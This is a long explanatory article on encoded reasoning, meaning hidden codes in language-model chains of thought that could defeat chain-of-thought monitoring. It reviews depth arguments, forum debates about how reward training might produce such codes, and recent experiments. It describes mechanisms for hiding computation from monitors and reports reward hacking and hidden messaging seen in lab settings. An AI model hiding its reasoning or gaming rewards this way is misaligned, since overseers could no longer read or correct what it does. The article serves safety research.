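# Hidden codes in chain-of-thought reasoning: the threat model, the capacity estimates and the early defenses

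## What encoded reasoning is and why it would defeat oversight

Encoded reasoning is a possible failure of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. A person or a second program can read this text, which makes it one of the few places where an overseer might notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. In encoded reasoning, the chain of thought looks like an ordinary explanation, but its wording also carries hidden intermediate results that the model later uses to reach its answer. The overseer would then approve the visible reasoning without seeing the results that the answer depended on.

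Researchers began to write about the problem in 2022. Their concern starts from the fact that, on hard tasks, the text a language model writes is part of its computation.

### Why written tokens add computation

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it runs through the whole stack once, from bottom to top, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer starts from the output of the layer below and works on every position in the text at the same time. A forward pass can therefore do a vast amount of work in parallel, but it can do only about as many serial steps (steps that need the result of the step before) as the network has layers.

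A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. Within the network, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down. To use a result from the upper layers in further computation in the lower ones, the model has to write it out as a token and read it on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

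A model with 96 layers that answers at once has about 96 serial steps in which to settle the first token of its answer. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, each building on the one before, the maximum rises to 96 × 1,000 = 96,000 steps. Fabien Roger (2023), in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, used the same count and cautioned that it overestimates the effective number of steps, because most tokens contain nothing useful. If only one token in ten moved the calculation forward, the model would still have 9,600 steps, a hundred times as many as without writing.

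A token also holds far less than the network's internal state, which is another reason to treat the product as a ceiling. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that a sequential model can imitate any transformer that writes N tokens if the sequential model's depth grows by a factor of N. The reverse does not hold in general. For instance, a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to make k lookups in a row, unless it is very large.

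Complexity theory strengthens the argument. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that, without a chain of thought, transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows. With T steps of chain of thought, they can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) finds that a chain of thought adds little power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length.

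Those theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, and a trained model may fall well short of that. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested this by training small transformers from scratch to work out the combined result of a sequence of operations from a finite group, such as a series of shuffles. The networks reached perfect accuracy at every input length with a chain of thought, and fell to chance when the chain was erased. Networks that worked without a chain did only as well as the theory allows once the input was too long for their depth.

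"Layer" is a loose unit, since a single layer contains several operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replace it with a count of elementary operations. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation that a system can do without passing through something a human can read. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculate upper bounds between 4,490 for the smallest version they examined and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, work with a close variant and give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

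depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 96-layer model is 12,288 units wide and the text is 1,000 tokens long, each layer counts as 56 + 10 + 17 = 83 operations, and a forward pass counts as 7,968. This unit is finer, but the total still depends on the number of layers.

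### Reading the reasoning as a form of oversight

If a model has to write in order to solve hard problems, an overseer can read what it writes. In August 2022, Tamera Lanham's research proposal *Externalized reasoning oversight* suggested making language models reason out loud and searching that reasoning for deception, power-seeking and anything else overseers would not approve of. An overseer who can't see the reasoning has to infer these from the model's final outputs.

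Her proposal depends on three conditions. First, researchers need tests of whether a model's reasoning is authentic. Lanham defined the term loosely, and Roger summarizes it as reasoning that is complete, hides nothing, and actually causes the answer. Overseers can alter a step in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, though Lanham judged the tests she had devised far from foolproof. Second, developers need to build models that pass. Because a model with fewer layers can do fewer serial steps in a forward pass, one of her suggestions was to reduce the number of layers so that more of the work has to go through the text. Third, such a model must remain competitive with ordinary ones, which having fewer layers could prevent.

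The remaining condition is the oversight itself. Automated tools could scan the reasoning while a model runs and stop an action when they find something objectionable. Developers could also train the model on human approval of its reasoning. Lanham thought this second use called for particular care and warned specifically of hidden messages in the text. Training on approval rewards reasoning that looks acceptable to the reader, so a model can earn the reward either by reasoning acceptably or by wording objectionable reasoning so that the reader doesn't notice it.

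Even if Lanham's method fully succeeded, it would miss some dangers, because a plan may do great harm through a side effect that appears nowhere in the reasoning. She accepted that the method was aimed at objectionable reasoning, not at every bad outcome.

Roger's essay of March 2023 asked in what kind of world this approach would be enough. He set out three "Translucent Thoughts" hypotheses:

- The first AGIs, by which he meant the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks, will have LLMs at their core.
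- No single forward pass of an LLM can find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
- LLMs will solve complex tasks by using English text, for example by writing chains of thought or by prompting other LLMs.

He put the probability that all of this holds at around 20%, conditional on AGI arriving before 2030. The safety argument depends mostly on the middle hypothesis, which Roger supported with rough numbers. He extrapolated from existing models to argue that networks with many more than 2,000 layers would cost too much to train before 2030. A person, by comparison, needs minutes to think of a complex deceptive plan, which amounts to more than 100,000 serial steps if a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. A model would also have to reason about its own position, such as whether it is currently in training and what behavior would keep its goals intact, and he expected this reasoning to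 take too many steps for one pass.

Roger's guess about the number of layers has held up, at least for models that outsiders can check. Sheffield and colleagues find no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000 on their measure. By their formula, a 2,000-layer version of the example above would have a depth of 166,000. The comparison with neurons is much weaker evidence. Roger acknowledged that a trained network might need far fewer steps than a brain, and that a system extraordinarily good at hacking might do enormous damage by following simple heuristics, without a long plan. He also thought that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, might be more powerful than he expected and produce a working language that humans cannot follow.

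He chose the word "translucent" with some care, since his third hypothesis requires only that the model use human language to some extent. He granted that after further training the English might come "packed with hidden information", though he did not expect this from models that had only learned to predict human text. A system could therefore satisfy all three hypotheses and still be unsafe.

This is also why Roger cared less than Lanham about two parts of authenticity. First, an explanation may be incomplete because the model did some steps within a forward pass, but by hypothesis those steps are too few to make up a dangerous plan. Second, an explanation may have no causal link to the answer, and a model that produces many of these will set off false alarms. But on an extremely hard task, the model must write out at least some of the steps its answer depends on, and an overseer can find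 them there. Hidden information breaks this argument because the overseer can't read those steps even though they are on the page. The reasoning seems sound to me only as long as the limit on single forward passes holds; if a dangerous plan fits into one pass, incomplete explanations matter again.

### What counts as encoded reasoning

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) defines the terms that later work uses. Text steganography is the practice of hiding a message in text that appears to contain none. To do this, an LLM must be able both to put information into the text and to get it out again. Encoded reasoning is the special case in which the hidden message consists of intermediate steps towards the model's own answer. For example, when several phrasings of a sentence would serve the user equally well, the model can use its choice among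 them to record a result that it reads back later in the same text.

Reasoning is faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer, and it can be unfaithful in other ways that are easy to confuse with a hidden code. Sometimes the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Lanham's summary of two papers from the AI company Anthropic, reports that whether this happens depends on the task and the size of the model. An overseer can detect it by changing the reasoning and seeing that the answer stays the same.

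A model may also justify its answer after giving it. Roger gives the example of a chatbot that answers "A" and then spends four paragraphs explaining why. Whether or not the explanation is correct, the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

Some computation never reaches the text. A model can do part of a problem in its internal activations and write down only the rest, or nothing. Filler tokens, whose content does not matter, allow more of this hidden computation by giving the network extra positions to compute on. They add parallel work but do not lengthen the longest serial computation, because they do not carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

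In all of these cases the hidden work has to fit within the depth of one forward pass, about 96 steps in the example. Encoded reasoning avoids that limit. The answer does depend on the text, as it would in an honest explanation, but on features of the wording that the overseer takes to be arbitrary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when nobody can read the intermediate steps, the opaque path no longer ends at each token, and the depth of a forward pass is multiplied by the number of steps in the chain. Their calculation is for models that pass internal states forward in place of words, but the same arithmetic gives an upper limit for a hidden code. In the example, 1,000 unreadable tokens would raise the unobserved serial work from 96 steps to as many as 96,000. How close a real code could come to this depends on how much information it can fit into the wording.

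This is the sense in which Roger and Greenblatt say encoded reasoning could be more powerful than reasoning inside a single pass. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* (2025), a forum post, ranks it as the most dangerous type of unfaithful reasoning because it directly undermines monitoring. Measures of depth don't detect it. Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary tokens as readable even if later training has made them illegible in practice, so that developers can calculate the depth figure before training begins. A low figure therefore shows that a model can do only limited computation between tokens, but it doesn't show what the tokens mean.

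Obfuscated reasoning is a wider category than encoded reasoning. It covers any reasoning worded so that a monitor misses its point, for instance through euphemism or a plausible cover story, even if it contains no code.

The definition of encoded reasoning does not require a model to intend to conceal anything, although words like "hide" suggest that it does. Ray (2022), in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, stressed that it needs neither deception nor any representation of what other minds know; training that rewards correct answers might favor wordings that happen to help. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model does not intend to deceive anyone and still not know whether its chain of thought means what it appears to mean.

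### The 2025 case for monitoring

By 2025 developers were training reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they act. The earlier proposal to monitor chains of thought had become practical, and some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, including Roger and Greenblatt, restated the case for it. Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious or harmful interactions, which the developer can then block or review.

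Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought might work. A model can do some tasks only by writing its reasoning down, and on others it tends to write it down anyway. This tendency has been useful in practice. For example, models that exploit a flaw in their reward function have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But a tendency can disappear under pressure, so the stronger safety argument is based on the tasks where the model must write its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property, which holds that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can understand it by default.

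The serial-step count supports only the claim about memory. For the claim about understanding, the authors rely on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text and so learns to use words as humans do. They acknowledge that a model could come to use tokens with entirely different meanings, or could show benign reasoning while hiding the incriminating part. They are also unsure whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning.

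Their title calls the opportunity "fragile", partly because some architectures could let a model reason in continuous internal states without putting its thoughts into words. This became less hypothetical in 2026. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole block of text over repeated rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if nobody can read the states between rounds, but only 1.1 times if somebody can. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a substantially less monitorable chain of thought than its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible contributor but call the cause unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

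The other reasons for fragility concern training, and they apply even if the architecture doesn't change. Outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not specifically encourage legible reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect drift away from readable English to become more likely as developers scale this training up. Process supervision, which approves or penalizes the reasoning steps themselves, raises Lanham's worry again that training may reward reasoning for looking good. Training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues write that the field does not yet know which kinds of optimization pressure make a chain of thought harder to monitor, or how much of each it takes.

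## Arguments from 2022 and 2023 that training could produce a hidden code

Before anyone had reported encoded reasoning in a language model, two writers on AI safety forums described how it might arise. A Ray published a post on 8 August 2022. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote a series of comments in 2023 under an essay that Fabien Roger had posted in November 2022. Both argued from the way developers train models and ran no experiments.

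### A clue that only the first step sees

*Steganography in chain of thought reasoning* begins with what Ray calls the "null space" of language, the many ways to say the same thing. A hungry person can say "I'm hungry" or "It's time for lunch", and punctuation, word order and sentence structure can vary too. Ray then argues that because developers score a chain of thought by its result, optimization pressure strengthens any pattern in the wording that helps produce a good result, whether or not a human can see it.

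In Ray's scenario, a developer starts with a pretrained model and trains it in a loop. The model writes several chains of thought for a task, and the developer scores them with an outside measure, such as accuracy or human feedback, and adds the successful ones to a training set. The developer then trains the model on a sample from that set, with a KL penalty to keep its output probabilities close to those of the pretrained model. The model can see a clue about the correct answer when it writes the first step of each chain, but not when it writes the later steps.

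At first, the choice between equivalent wordings is random. Eventually, some of these choices correlate by chance with the clue in the successful chains, and training on those chains strengthens the correlation. Ray expected the KL penalty to push this correlation into interchangeable wordings, where the penalty would be smallest, though a commenter disputed this. Guesses in the later steps become more accurate than they should be, while a human reader sees only an ordinary explanation.

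A small invented example gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the answer is either "left" or "right", the clue reveals which, and the first step contains either "so" or "thus". The developer samples 200 chains, half with each clue. The later step guesses blindly, so about 100 chains succeed. Among the 50 successes where the answer was "left", 28 happen to contain "so", and among the 50 where it was "right", 28 happen to contain "thus". A model that copies these proportions will write "so" for "left" 56% of the time, and will guess "left" after "so" 56% of the time. Its success rate becomes

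0.56 × 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.44 = 50.72%

If both proportions rose to 90%, the rate would be 82%. But the first round adds only about one and a half successes per 200 chains, while chance alone typically moves that count by about seven. The mechanism therefore works in principle, but such a weak link might disappear in a real training run before it could grow.

Several of Ray's premises are well established. Rewarding outcomes reinforces everything in a successful chain, including wording that contributed nothing. Developers already train models on their own successful samples, and Ray stressed that this would be enough to produce a code, without elaborate reinforcement learning. Language offers many wordings for one meaning, although a commenter pointed out that people read moods and hints into the differences, so fewer wordings are interchangeable than it seems. Ray's claim that training would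 turn random variation into a working code is a conjecture.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) tested part of this in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. In one run, they had a model write out solutions to a packing puzzle but rewarded it only for its final answer to an unrelated hidden calculation. The larger of two models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached 100% accuracy by step 30 and recorded its intermediate results in the puzzle solutions, though it wasn't rewarded for recording them. The smaller model stayed at chance. Outcome reward can therefore lead a model to adopt a hidden code. However, the prompt had described the code, so the run didn't test whether a model would discover one from random wording.

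### Why a model would not simply write the clue down

A commenter under Ray's post asked why training would favor hiding the clue, since openly stating a useful fact from the first step should help the later steps at least as much. The commenter saw more reason for concern when a model has to prepare for a later pass that lacks the information. For example, if a model takes notes on a passage and then answers questions from the notes alone, training would reward it for packing as much as possible into the notes.

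Ray replied that training could favor a code when the open wording of a reasoning step is improbable under the pretrained model. This might happen when a step calls for a new term or a thought experiment, which ordinary text seldom contains, and a hidden signal might then incur a smaller KL penalty. Ray called this point speculative and agreed that models would mostly reason openly when the reasoning is straightforward and close to what people write.

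An early experiment by Roger fits the commenter's view. In a control run for *Some negative steganography results*, from December 2023, he removed a constraint against obvious hints about an age. The model learned to use such hints often, and its accuracy rose above 70%. When a model can pass information openly, training puts little pressure on it to develop a code. Ray's scenario therefore needs something that discourages openness, such as a penalty on stating the clue, and the post doesn't establish how often ordinary training does this.

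### The experiment Ray proposed

Ray thought that demonstrating and measuring the phenomenon mattered more than finding remedies. The post sketches an experiment in which the first prompt contains hidden information about the answer to a trivia question or a probability game, and later steps omit that prompt. One simple version uses a chain of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model writes an explanation and picks an option. Its earlier responses stay in its context, so their wording can carry information to later questions.

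The "edge" is the gain in performance over a model that never had the hidden information. With four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. If the wording of the first step narrowed the options to two, accuracy would rise to 50%, an edge of 25 percentage points. Two independent choices between wordings could identify the right option every time, for an edge of 75 points.

Ray proposed training the model with the loop described above while varying the strength of the KL penalty and the amount of noise added to the prompt. If the hypothesis is right, an edge should develop during training and become clearer as the noise falls. Plotting performance against the penalty would show how far the model must depart from ordinary language to gain a given edge. Researchers could also read the chains and try to decode them.

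An edge alone would not prove that a code exists, since the model might have stated the clue in plain words. To tell the two cases apart, another commenter suggested having a person reword the steps without changing their meaning, then checking whether performance drops. If the edge survives, the information was in the meaning of the steps. If training produces no edge even when the model is penalized for stating the clue openly, that counts against Ray's mechanism, at least for that model and amount of training.

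### Short answers and idle computation

Ray's scenario depends on a clue that is unavailable to some steps, but Gwern's argument doesn't require one, because the hidden information is the model's own partial work. In a November essay, Roger had warned that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, could make the model's reasoning hard to decipher. Gwern wanted to give a more concrete reason than the precedent of CycleGAN, an image-translation network that had learned to hide data in its pictures.

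Gwern started from a known weakness of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When asked a hard question with several steps, it usually answered at once and got it wrong, because answers in human text tend to follow directly after questions. It did better when a prompt led it to write out the steps. Gwern then supposed that raters like answers to be both short and correct. The model cannot openly satisfy both preferences, because it has to write out the steps to get the answer right.

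A model might work on a question covertly, because even a token that is easy to predict takes a full forward pass. Gwern argued that much of that computation is wasted when the model writes a stock phrase about being a language model. If the model could work on the question during those tokens and record the results in its choice of words, it could give a short answer that was also right.

In Gwern's example, a model is asked "42 * 42?" and gives two answers similar probabilities. By chance, the word "a" earlier in its response slightly raises the probability of the lower answer. In one training run, the model happens to write "a", gives the lower answer, and is right. The reward then makes the model more likely to write "a" and more likely to give the lower answer after it. Later, the placement of commas becomes linked to the answer in a similar way, and the two signals together can distinguish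 four possibilities instead of two. The process continues until the bland opening of the response contains a code of, "say, 25 bits", followed by the correct answer, 1,764.

Gwern's figure of 25 bits is an illustration that did not come from a model or a calculation. It would be a large amount, enough to distinguish about 33.6 million (2²⁵) possibilities, while 11 bits are enough to single out any whole number up to 2,047. According to *How dangerous is encoded reasoning*, the few published attempts to elicit encoded reasoning by 2025 had achieved only rudimentary hiding or a single bit.

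The example also leaves out how the model decides when to write "a". Writing it more often helps only on questions where the lower answer is correct, so the model must write something else when the higher one is. In Ray's scenario, the model can tell from the clue which answer is right. In Gwern's, it has to work that out during the opening words, and the code helps only if the model couldn't do the same work when it reaches the answer, because the problem needs more serial steps than one forward pass allows. For instance, a model might calculate 42 × 40 = 1,680 in one pass, record the result in its wording, and add 84 in a later pass.

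### Whether the premises about raters and spare capacity hold

The premise that raters reward short answers fits the evidence badly. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model was excessively verbose, partly because trainers "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". A commenter in Gwern's thread made a similar point about GPT-4, which followed in 2023. When asked for the maximum number of points where a circle and a triangle can intersect, GPT-4 correctly answered 6, then explained the steps anyway.

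Gwern replied that the fair comparison was with a pretrained model prompted to be equally accurate, and that in his experiments with poetry such models rambled for longer. He may be right that RLHF cuts off some digressions. But his argument depends on raters having penalized models for showing their working, and OpenAI's description suggests they tended to reward it.

The commenter also objected that an opening phrase can carry a code only if its wording varies, and that carrying more information requires a longer phrase, which the raters were supposed to dislike. Gwern answered that he had seen many slight variants of ChatGPT's stock paragraph. OpenAI listed overuse of such phrases among the model's faults, but a phrase repeated without variation carries no hidden bits.

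The same commenter predicted that a developer who wanted short answers would let one model reason at length and have another summarize the result. A later comment noted that OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in 2024, worked in roughly this way. Then a preference for short answers puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. Gwern had partly anticipated this objection, since he expected developers to penalize long scratchpads. Such a penalty would restore the pressure he described, but only if it were strong enough to cut into reasoning that the model needs.

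A standard transformer does the same amount of computation for easy and hard tokens, but it is less certain that it can use the spare computation on another problem. Schulz and colleagues found that models learned to hide a number they had been given, and to calculate in an openly strange format, far more readily than they learned to calculate inside innocuous text. They suspect that the combination is too much for one forward pass, which must read the last hidden value, advance the calculation, encode the new value and continue the visible text. They did not test this explanation directly.

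The exception was the packing puzzle, where models learned to hide calculations much more easily. Its solutions contain many arbitrary choices, so the model has almost no other work to do when it writes the tokens that carry the code. If this explanation is right, the spare capacity Gwern described exists mainly where the visible text takes little work to produce. A stock preamble also takes little work, but it offers few choices that could carry a code.

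Researchers could test Gwern's argument directly by training a model with a length penalty on questions it cannot answer in one forward pass. If accuracy rose, they could replace the model's opening words with a fixed phrase and see whether the gain disappeared. If the model did just as well with the fixed phrase, it would not be using a code in its opening words. If long training under strong pressure for brevity produced no gain that depended on those words, the argument would be much weaker.

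### How a code could spread to later models

Gwern's second claim was that a hidden code would only need to arise once. Developers train new models partly on text from the internet, which includes the output of earlier models. If one model's responses contained a code, the opening words of a response would help predict the answer that followed. A later model could therefore lower its error in pretraining by learning to read the code. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen an existing tendency to use the code, and the later model's output would pass the code on.

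Gwern called this a tragedy of the commons, because a single developer who failed to suppress a code could contaminate the training data of all the others. He expected larger models to be more vulnerable, since they learn a pattern from fewer examples. He proposed testing this by adding a known code to the outputs of models of various sizes during reinforcement learning and checking whether the larger ones pick it up more readily.

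He thought the incentive would remain even if a later model could reason openly at unlimited length. Suppose an earlier model made a mistake in its hidden calculation and so gave a wrong answer. A later model that solves the problem correctly will fail to predict the token in the text, while one that can decode the earlier model's mistake will predict it.

Developers train on text that other models wrote, and networks pick up accidental regularities in their data. Gwern compared the code to chance associations in a dataset between nouns in the questions and particular answers, which a network soon learns to exploit. The rest of the argument is conjecture. A weak code in a small share of the training text would improve prediction only slightly, and the model would have to learn it in competition with everything else in the data. The argument also lacks an account of where the first code comes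 from. Unless a model develops one or someone deliberately puts one into the data, there is no code to spread.

Gwern thought developers might do that themselves by using watermarks. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a developer identify a model's text later, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was then exploring one for OpenAI. Gwern described it as a hidden message, such as the model's version and the user's name. He argued that any part of the pattern a later model could predict would give that model a ready-made channel for other information.

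Gwern made an exception for a watermark that is cryptographically indistinguishable from random noise, and the disagreement in the thread was about this exception. A commenter replied that Aaronson's method changed only the source of the random numbers that pick each token. The software needs such numbers anyway, and ordinary training would not break the cryptography behind them. If the commenter was right about the design, Gwern's exception covers it. His warning applies to cruder watermarks, but even their message only tells who produced a text. A model would still have to learn to put the intermediate results of its own calculations into the same channel.

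Researchers could test whether training on watermarked text makes models better at hiding information by training a series of models on watermarked text and comparing them with models trained on the same text without the watermark. The claim would lose support if both groups were equally poor at hiding information.

### Capability, fidelity and readability

Like pressure for brevity, restrictions on what a model may say could discourage open reasoning. In another comment, Gwern imagined a model that must explain each credit score without referring to race, even though race would improve its predictions. The model could obey the rule in its visible reasoning while using the wording to record what it had inferred about race from the applicant's ZIP code and spending. Anyone who judged the model by how accurate its scores were and how acceptable its explanations were would then be rewarding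 the code.

Process supervision can create an incentive to develop a hidden code, as Lanham had warned. Some evidence supports a weaker form of this worry. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, 2025) found that models penalized for using certain strings in their reasoning learned to substitute others. Schulz and colleagues note that the reasoning remained legible, so this falls short of hiding a calculation in innocuous text.

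Gwern's broader claim was that process supervision has to trade off three goals: superhuman capability at a task, causal fidelity (his term for faithful reasoning) and readability for humans. He argued that a developer can have any two:

- A capable model with a faithful record of its reasoning will use steps that people cannot fully understand.
- A faithful and readable record limits the model to the fallible concepts that people use.
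- A capable model with a readable explanation will give a simplified story that is not how it reached the answer.

Gwern's main example was the chess endgame table, a database that lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Its moves are perfect, but no short explanation covers them all. A player can give a vague reason, such as that the rook needs to become active, or follow the exact calculation through an enormous number of steps. Gwern also pointed to Google DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero. As these systems improved, their moves matched those of human experts more and more often, until the systems surpassed the experts and the agreement began to fall.

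The chess examples make it plausible that some superhuman skill has no short explanation, but they do not establish that the same is true of most tasks. A reader can check each line of a long proof even when no one can grasp the whole, so a developer might keep all three goals by accepting very long transcripts. An unreadable record is also different from a hidden code, because an overseer who looks at an endgame table knows that they do not understand it. The trade-off is a reason to expect illegible reasoning from superhuman systems, but they would produce innocuous text with a second meaning only if training also rewarded looking readable.

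One commenter in the thread accepted the trade-off but argued that superhuman capability is not necessary in the near term, especially for a great deal of AI safety research. The commenter suggested that developers could give up superhuman capability, keep fidelity and readability, and have a safe system at about human level. The commenter found it scary to depend on laboratories choosing not to go further, or on someone forbidding them to, but did not think such restraint impossible.

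The reply works only if a human-level system doesn't already face the same tension, and Gwern claimed in his point about raters that GPT-3 did. His three-way choice would be wrong as a general rule if a system clearly exceeded human experts, readers could follow its reasoning, and changing individual steps altered its answers as those readers predicted.

### Gwern's forecast, checked in 2026

Gwern ended his first comment by saying that readers should "probably take it for granted" that steganography in neural networks, "or something even stranger", would emerge within the next few years. He added that it might already have happened, since in a world with hidden codes, models would cheat on benchmarks, improve at multi-step problems with each generation and produce less varied text after reinforcement learning. All of these have other explanations, however, so observing them is only weak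 evidence of hidden codes.

More than three years later, in September 2026, Schulz and colleagues wrote that encoded reasoning, which they call "steganographic reasoning", had "not yet been observed in a production model". They offer three possible explanations: current training may put little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over their own chains of thought, or the skill may be hard to learn even under pressure.

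A lack of observed hidden codes would be weak evidence by itself that models don't use them, because a good code is hard to detect. Tests that ask models to hide their reasoning are more informative, since the result doesn't depend on whether a model has its own reason to hide it. *NEST* (2026) tested 34 models by prompting and found that current frontier models could not sustain a calculation while hiding it in an unrelated answer. For every combination of model and task type, meaningless filler tokens worked better than the hidden channel.

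Read loosely, part of the forecast has come true. Researchers have reported that, in laboratory settings, reinforcement learning against a monitor can lead models to pass hidden messages. But those models concealed information they already had, whereas Gwern's argument was about hiding the steps of a calculation. Judging by the public evidence, the forecast of encoded reasoning has not come true for deployed models.

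The results do not rule out that stronger models could learn a hidden code. Schulz and colleagues tested frontier models only by prompting, the weakest of their methods, and used reinforcement learning on small and midsized models. In each setting where only some models learned to calculate in hidden form, the more capable model did so.

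## Arguments about how much training pressure a hidden code would need

Roger, in the essay Gwern was answering, argued more narrowly that a model which has only learned to predict human text will reason openly, and that reinforcement learning removes this protection. Neither writer calculated how strong the reward would have to be, or what else would have to be true, for a code to be worth having.

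### Why a model that only predicts text would reason openly

Roger compared a single forward pass to human intuition and a chain of thought to deliberate thinking. He argued that a model trained on prediction alone can use only the patterns in its training data, and that human writing contains almost no reasoning that a determined reader could not decipher. To hide its reasoning, such a model would have to work out for itself why and how to do so, which takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows. If the model spread the work over several passes, the plan would appear in the text before there was any code to conceal it.

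A commenter added a point about pretraining that seems stronger than Roger's own. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing text, and whatever it predicts, the next position receives the token from that text. A signal in the model's own predictions would never reach a later step, so it couldn't reduce the model's error and training wouldn't strengthen it. The commenter also noted that working out a code in writing doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that invented one in one chain of thought would have to invent it again in the next.

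In reinforcement learning, the model reads its own tokens, and a reward for the result strengthens the whole chain. Roger said this gives a model the chance to create "coordination with itself". If developers ignore the scratchpad, nothing keeps it understandable. If they give feedback on it, the model can still get more reward by using helpful information that the overseers don't want it to use, as long as they can't see it.

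He expected milder forms of selection to be much safer. For example, a developer can sample N answers from a model that imitates people and keep the best one, which makes any behavior at most N times as common. If the model wrote in a working code once in a million answers, keeping the best of 100 would raise the rate to at most one in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round of training builds on the behavior that the previous round strengthened.

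Roger listed ways he could be wrong. A model might find both a motive and a method for steganography within one forward pass. Models might already put significant information into their text by default, for instance by establishing the context in the opening words so that later passes can recognize it with less work. Predictive training might favor steganography for reasons he hadn't thought of, and developers might find ways to stop reinforcement learning from teaching it. He also assumed that text with undecipherable reasoning was too rare on the internet to matter, and asked whether anyone was checking that assumption.

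Another commenter pointed out that human text also contains riddles, allusions and dense jargon. A model that imitated these could describe a dangerous plan in references that a hurried reviewer would miss. This would be obfuscated reasoning rather than a hidden code, but it would require no reinforcement learning.

More recent evidence supports Roger's view that the method is a real obstacle. Schulz and colleagues gave eight models the reason in their instructions and had them design their own schemes, then try to calculate in them while answering an ordinary query. Hardly any combination of model and scheme was both accurate and inconspicuous, including those using schemes the researchers supplied. The models answered without a separate chain of thought, so the test doesn't show what they could do with time to plan.

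### When a model would rather hide a fact than state it

Even under reinforcement learning, a code has to offer some advantage over plain words, as Vaniver objected in a comment on *Steganography in chain of thought reasoning*. Hiding reasoning is therefore useful only when stating it openly is penalized, disadvantageous or impossible.

Vaniver saw a risk in notes for a later pass, and also in having a model split a question into subquestions for separate copies of itself to answer. The model might encode the original question in the wording of the subquestions, which would undo the separation the developer wanted.

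Ray replied that stopping early is rarely the best policy on a hard problem, since more computation usually improves the answer. Researchers had so far done little to penalize long reasoning, but Ray thought this could change once running costs mattered. A length penalty does discourage a model from spelling out its reasoning, but by itself it favors any kind of brevity. Abbreviations and private jargon are easier to develop than a code, and an overseer would notice them. A length penalty would favor innocuous wording only if something else in training discouraged visible shorthand.

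Ray's other reply was about new terms and other improbable wordings. Vaniver had explicitly set aside the case of a model that invents a language for new ideas, so the two disagreed less than they seemed to. Whether a code would be the less penalized way to convey a new idea depends on how the KL penalty applies to it.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

Ray had claimed that a KL penalty would push hidden signals into the choice between interchangeable wordings, where the penalty would not apply. A commenter objected that GPT-3 assigns different probabilities to phrasings that mean the same to a person. On this account, the penalty depends on whether a text matches GPT-3's most likely continuations, not on whether it means the same to a human. A code could still avoid the penalty wherever GPT-3 assigned the alternative wordings equal probability.

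The commenter then said that most of this was wrong and gave a simpler objection. KL divergence is zero only if two models give the same probabilities to everything. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack". A model that always writes the first still incurs a KL penalty, because its probabilities differ from the reference model's.

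Ray agreed that any change in the probabilities is penalized, but maintained that the penalty for hiding information is smallest where the reference model is most uncertain about what comes next, so optimization pressure would push the information there. The commenter expected the opposite. Language models learn nearly perfect grammar early and coherent ideas slowly, so a pretrained model predicts grammar more confidently than content. The commenter argued that changing what the text says would therefore convey something useful at a smaller penalty than writing it oddly.

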